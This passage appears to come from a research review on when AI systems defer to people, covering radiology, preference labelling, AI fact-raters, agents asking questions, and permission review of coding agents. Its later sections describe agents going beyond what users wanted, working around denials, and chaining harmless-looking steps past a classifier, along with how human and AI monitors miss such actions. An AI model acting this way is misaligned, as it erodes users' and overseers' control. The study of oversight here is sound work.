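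Responses to advice can also change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but 12% by the second year. By then, a delegation policy based on their first months would have used an outdated estimate of how they respond to advice, although the drop doesn't show that they had become more accurate.

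### Comparing rules at the same workload

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) later analyzed the readings of 159 of Agarwal's radiologists. Each case could go to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI. If human time is treated as free, choosing among these case by case raises the average score by 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, over using the best single option for every case.

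The two policies differ in the share of cases people decide, but this can't by itself explain the gain, because mixing the three options at random gives an average of their scores, which can't exceed the best of them. The same reasoning applies to CoDoC when it beats both the model and the readers on both measures. These results are evidence that choosing cases by score is better than choosing them at random, but they don't show whether choosing them by comparing the model with the person is better than choosing those where the model is least confident.

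CoDoC, MASAI and the radiologist experiment leave that question open, because none of them compares the two rules at an equal deferral rate. Hospitals could make that comparison with existing records, but would need many. Suppose two rules each defer 30% of the 25,856 English women and have nine tenths of those women in common. Each rule then defers about 780 women whom the other leaves to the model. At the average cancer rate, each of those groups contains about 12 cancers, so even a large difference between the rules could be due to chance.

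## Choosing which language-model outputs and actions people review

A hospital often learns later whether a patient had cancer. People who supervise language models rarely get such confirmation, because the only record of whether a reply was good may be another person's opinion. Reviewers' time is also limited, so developers who train or test a model have to choose which replies people judge. Developers face a similar choice with agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. An agent may need to ask a person for information or for permission to act.

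### Which comparisons need a human label

Developers often train language models on preference comparisons. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model on these choices to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The labeller can be a person or another AI model. In *HRLAIF* (2024), an AI labeller handled nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32, while three human annotators cost ¥6.3 for a single pair. Human labels for all 36 pairs of the nine answers would cost about ¥227. But the AI labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions, so the type of prompt can be used to decide which comparisons go to people.

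*RLTHF* (2025) selects individual pairs for people to review. An AI model first labels all the pairs, and a reward model learns from those labels. The reward model's scores then help identify which labels are probably wrong and which are probably right. People relabel the doubtful pairs, the next reward model trains on their labels and the trusted AI labels, and the cycle repeats.

This can find labels that conflict with the rest of the data but may miss a consistent bias. If the AI labeller always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn the same preference. Its scores will then agree with the labels, so people may never review those pairs. A random audit would expose the bias.

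Disagreement between AI judges is another possible signal. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three AI judges compared pairs of corrections to ungrammatical text, and four people then checked 100 of the pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of the pairs on which the judges had been unanimous and 57.9% of those on which they had split. These percentages are consistent with 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, so the difference could be due to chance. They also imply that people reached a consensus less often when the AI judges had split, so one person's label on such a pair may be an opinion that others don't share.

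### What a label is worth to the reward model

In fraud detection, reviewing a purchase is useful to the extent that it prevents an error on that purchase, whereas a preference label is useful to the extent that it improves the reward model. That improvement can be small even if the label corrects a mistake.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure this with Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. Under the usual assumption, a labeller prefers the first answer with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), where *d* is the difference between the two answers' scores. In the simplest case, with a single feature whose weight is 1, the information from one comparison is

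$$I = d^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

This gives 0.06 for *d* = 0.5, 0.44 for *d* = 2.4 and 0.09 for *d* = 6. Little can be learned about the feature by comparing two nearly identical answers, and the result of a very one-sided comparison is predictable. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend moderate score differences and a wide variety of answers.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) instead found it better to label the pairs with the smallest predicted differences and to spend more of the budget in early rounds of training. But its annotators were simulated, and every label cost the same. Real annotators may take longer to judge near-ties. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair. That project had people verify fewer than 500,000 pairs and curated tens of millions automatically.

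A developer can also choose what kind of judgement to pay for. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns how to split a fixed budget between correct labels and people's preferences among AI-generated labels.

These are all methods for deciding where a label would be useful, but none of the results above compares targeted selection with random selection at the same number of human labels.

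### An AI rater that passes on its doubtful verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used an AI rater's confidence to decide who should check a factual claim. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Skilled human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated those labels as correct.

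The AI rater split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict, so 31 out of 50 meant a confidence of 0.62. The system used the AI verdict if confidence was above 0.62, and otherwise used the majority verdict of people recruited through Prolific.

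| Who rates | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI rater's evidence | 91.3% |

The rule deferred 280 sentences, or about 15%. The AI rater judged 60.5% of them correctly and the majority vote of people 71.3%, so deferral corrected a net 30 sentences. Sending people 280 sentences at random would have lowered overall accuracy to about 86.7%, because people were less accurate than the AI rater on average. Choosing by confidence therefore made overall accuracy about 2.6 percentage points higher than random choice did, for the same human workload. The researchers picked the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably exaggerates the gain a little, although a range of thresholds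 below 0.74 also beat the AI rater alone.

Each net correction took roughly two hours of human rating. The 280 sentences averaged 5.5 ratings each, and at about 25 ratings an hour they took roughly 61 hours in total. The rule also left about 125 mistakes among the sentences on which the AI rater was confident, so even perfect human raters on the other 280 would have brought overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

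### Evidence helps until raters improve

Jain and colleagues also showed people different parts of the AI rater's work on the low-confidence sentences. Seeing search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict helped people when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, and brought no significant gain overall. The Serengeti study found a similar pattern.

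Practice may explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the raters who saw evidence worked later than the unassisted ones and could include people who had already taken part. In an even later round, unassisted individuals were right about 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing these more practised raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

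### Answers without a short list of verdicts

Jain's raters chose from a few verdicts, so the researchers could measure confidence by counting how often the AI rater repeated its verdict. For open-ended writing, confidence can be much less useful. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested AI judges on prose with no reference answer and found that all of them performed near chance while remaining confident. A confidence threshold would therefore leave most of those comparisons to a judge that did little better than chance. The paper's method passes uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge, which doesn't help when every judge performs near chance.

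When an AI judge is uncertain about a factual answer, it can look for more information before a person reviews the case. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web and tries again, and it flags the case for human review only if it is still uncertain. This method doesn't help with judgments that a web search can't settle, such as which of two poems is better.

Human error is also harder to measure on open-ended work. If neither the AI judge nor the human raters notice a subtle mistake in a report, both will be recorded as correct and the measured error gap will be zero, even if a specialist would have found the mistake.

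### Whether agents ask when information is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. It uses 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed or obscured. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a stop has to be. The agent can question a simulated human, a language model that reveals a missing piece only if the question targets it.

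The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, applies the F1 score to an agent's questions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it resolves by asking:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on database tasks, at 57.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest on coding tasks, at 41.1%.

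The next table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Model | Database: told / must ask | Gaps resolved | Coding: told / must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% / 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% / 1.3% | 27.0% |
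| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% / 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% / 9.4% | 34.6% |

The drop in solved tasks overstates how bad the agents are at asking. An agent must resolve every gap to pass, and a typical task has four, so an agent with an 80% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all of them only 41% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, but it is also low. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

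The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway, so a better uncertainty estimate alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each useless or repeated one. Under those two terms alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. A further reward depended on the share of gaps found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa. However, each test used only 30 tasks and the same kind of simulated human as in training. A real colleague might reply slowly or not know the answer.

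### How often an agent involves a person, and when

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates how often an agent involves a person from whether it does so at the right moments. An agent and a person each control a figure in a small maze, and the team succeeds when either figure reaches the target. On each turn, the agent moves its own figure or gives the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The researchers varied which figure started closer to the target. The table shows how often the agent gave the person the first move.

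| Model | Agent closer | Equal | Person closer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 28.3% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Command R involved the person most often, but not at the moments when their help was most useful. It was the only model that couldn't reliably solve the mazes alone. It finished just 22% of them, so it had reason to hand over far more of its moves than the other models did.

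Four of the paper's authors played all 480 games, and each figure in the first three columns comes from only 40 games, so the results don't describe people in general. The agents could also see the whole maze and work out who was closer, whereas in HiL-Bench an agent had to notice that something was missing from its instructions, which was evidently much harder.

### What a high approval rate shows

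Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of these requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

Careful and careless users can have the same high approval rate. Suppose two users each approve 97% of the same 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. The careful user rejects all 10 dangerous requests and 20 unnecessary ones. The careless user rejects 30 at random, which gives less than a one-in-three chance of catching at least one dangerous request.

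The rate also leaves out actions that never trigger a permission request. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and highly experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users, so they may have shifted their attention rather than reduced it.

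Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely than commands. They probably do, but people may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the rejection rates for plans and commands don't measure the same thing.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that checks the actions of OpenAI's agent, Codex. In an illustration based on internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The AI reviewer approved 713 and denied 7, and the agent stopped to ask the user in only 3 cases. Because the 99.1% approval rate reported in the paper is for an AI reviewer, it is no evidence about how carefully people review.

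### Planting dangerous requests

Researchers can test review quality directly by inserting requests that a careful person should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which uses an AI classifier to check actions instead, blocked 89% of the same commands.

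The testers also added little to the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic ran this test to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people asked for permission as the agent worked approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task, rejecting about 60%. The studies used different actions and sessions, and the gap between 13.6% and 60% suggests that no single rate of human error applies to permission requests.

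Review fails partly because some requests don't show what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. A person who can't see what that code would do is no better able than the agent to decide whether to run it.

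### Which actions to send to the user

Reviewers may catch more of an agent's dangerous actions if it asks them about fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument for reviewers who tire. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's two rates, suppose that an agent takes 300 actions, and that the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5% of those in later requests. If the agent asks about only the 20 riskiest actions, which include 90% of the dangerous ones, the user catches about 15% of all dangerous actions. If it asks about all 300, the user catches about 7%.

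Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions mainly by the harm they could do. It allows actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, which users can review and undo. A classifier checks most other actions. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so the error gap on these actions could be large if the approval request plainly describes the overwriting.

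It is hard to find those actions without also sending people many harmless ones. The classifier's quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 but flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. If the agent asked the user about every action that the first stage flags and the slower second stage clears, it would make about 810 extra requests per 10,000 harmless actions. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

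Users who decide in advance what the agent should ask about may block less of its overreach. Among the first 94 participants in the study of user-written policies, people who wrote such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered requests as they came up (95% interval 10 to 40). Only 16 of the participants had written rules.

### When one action changes the next

An agent carries on after a denial, whereas denying a purchase ends the case. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the 7 denials. An agent could also find another way to cause the same harm, so Claude Code instructs it not to work around a block.

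Allowing one action can also change what a later action does. An agent can write a script inside the project folder, where auto mode allows edits without a check, and later ask to run it. Each step looks harmless on its own, so Anthropic's classifier also examines the contents of any script the agent has written.

The value of a question depends on when the agent asks it. Suppose an agent on a 40-step task has a 20% chance of misreading an instruction, and a misreading spoils every later step. Asking at step 5 saves 7 steps of wasted work on average, while asking at step 38 saves less than half a step. A confidence threshold would treat the two moments alike because the agent's confidence is the same at both.

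But an agent can't ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks, it found 11% of the gaps from the written description alone and 61% when it could explore the database.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval as a way to reduce fatigue. Approving a plan also lets people review it early, when it is easy to change. But the agent may later do things the plan left out. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the folders the practitioners had opened to them. A rule that sends people only actions that cross a permission boundary would miss this kind of overreach.
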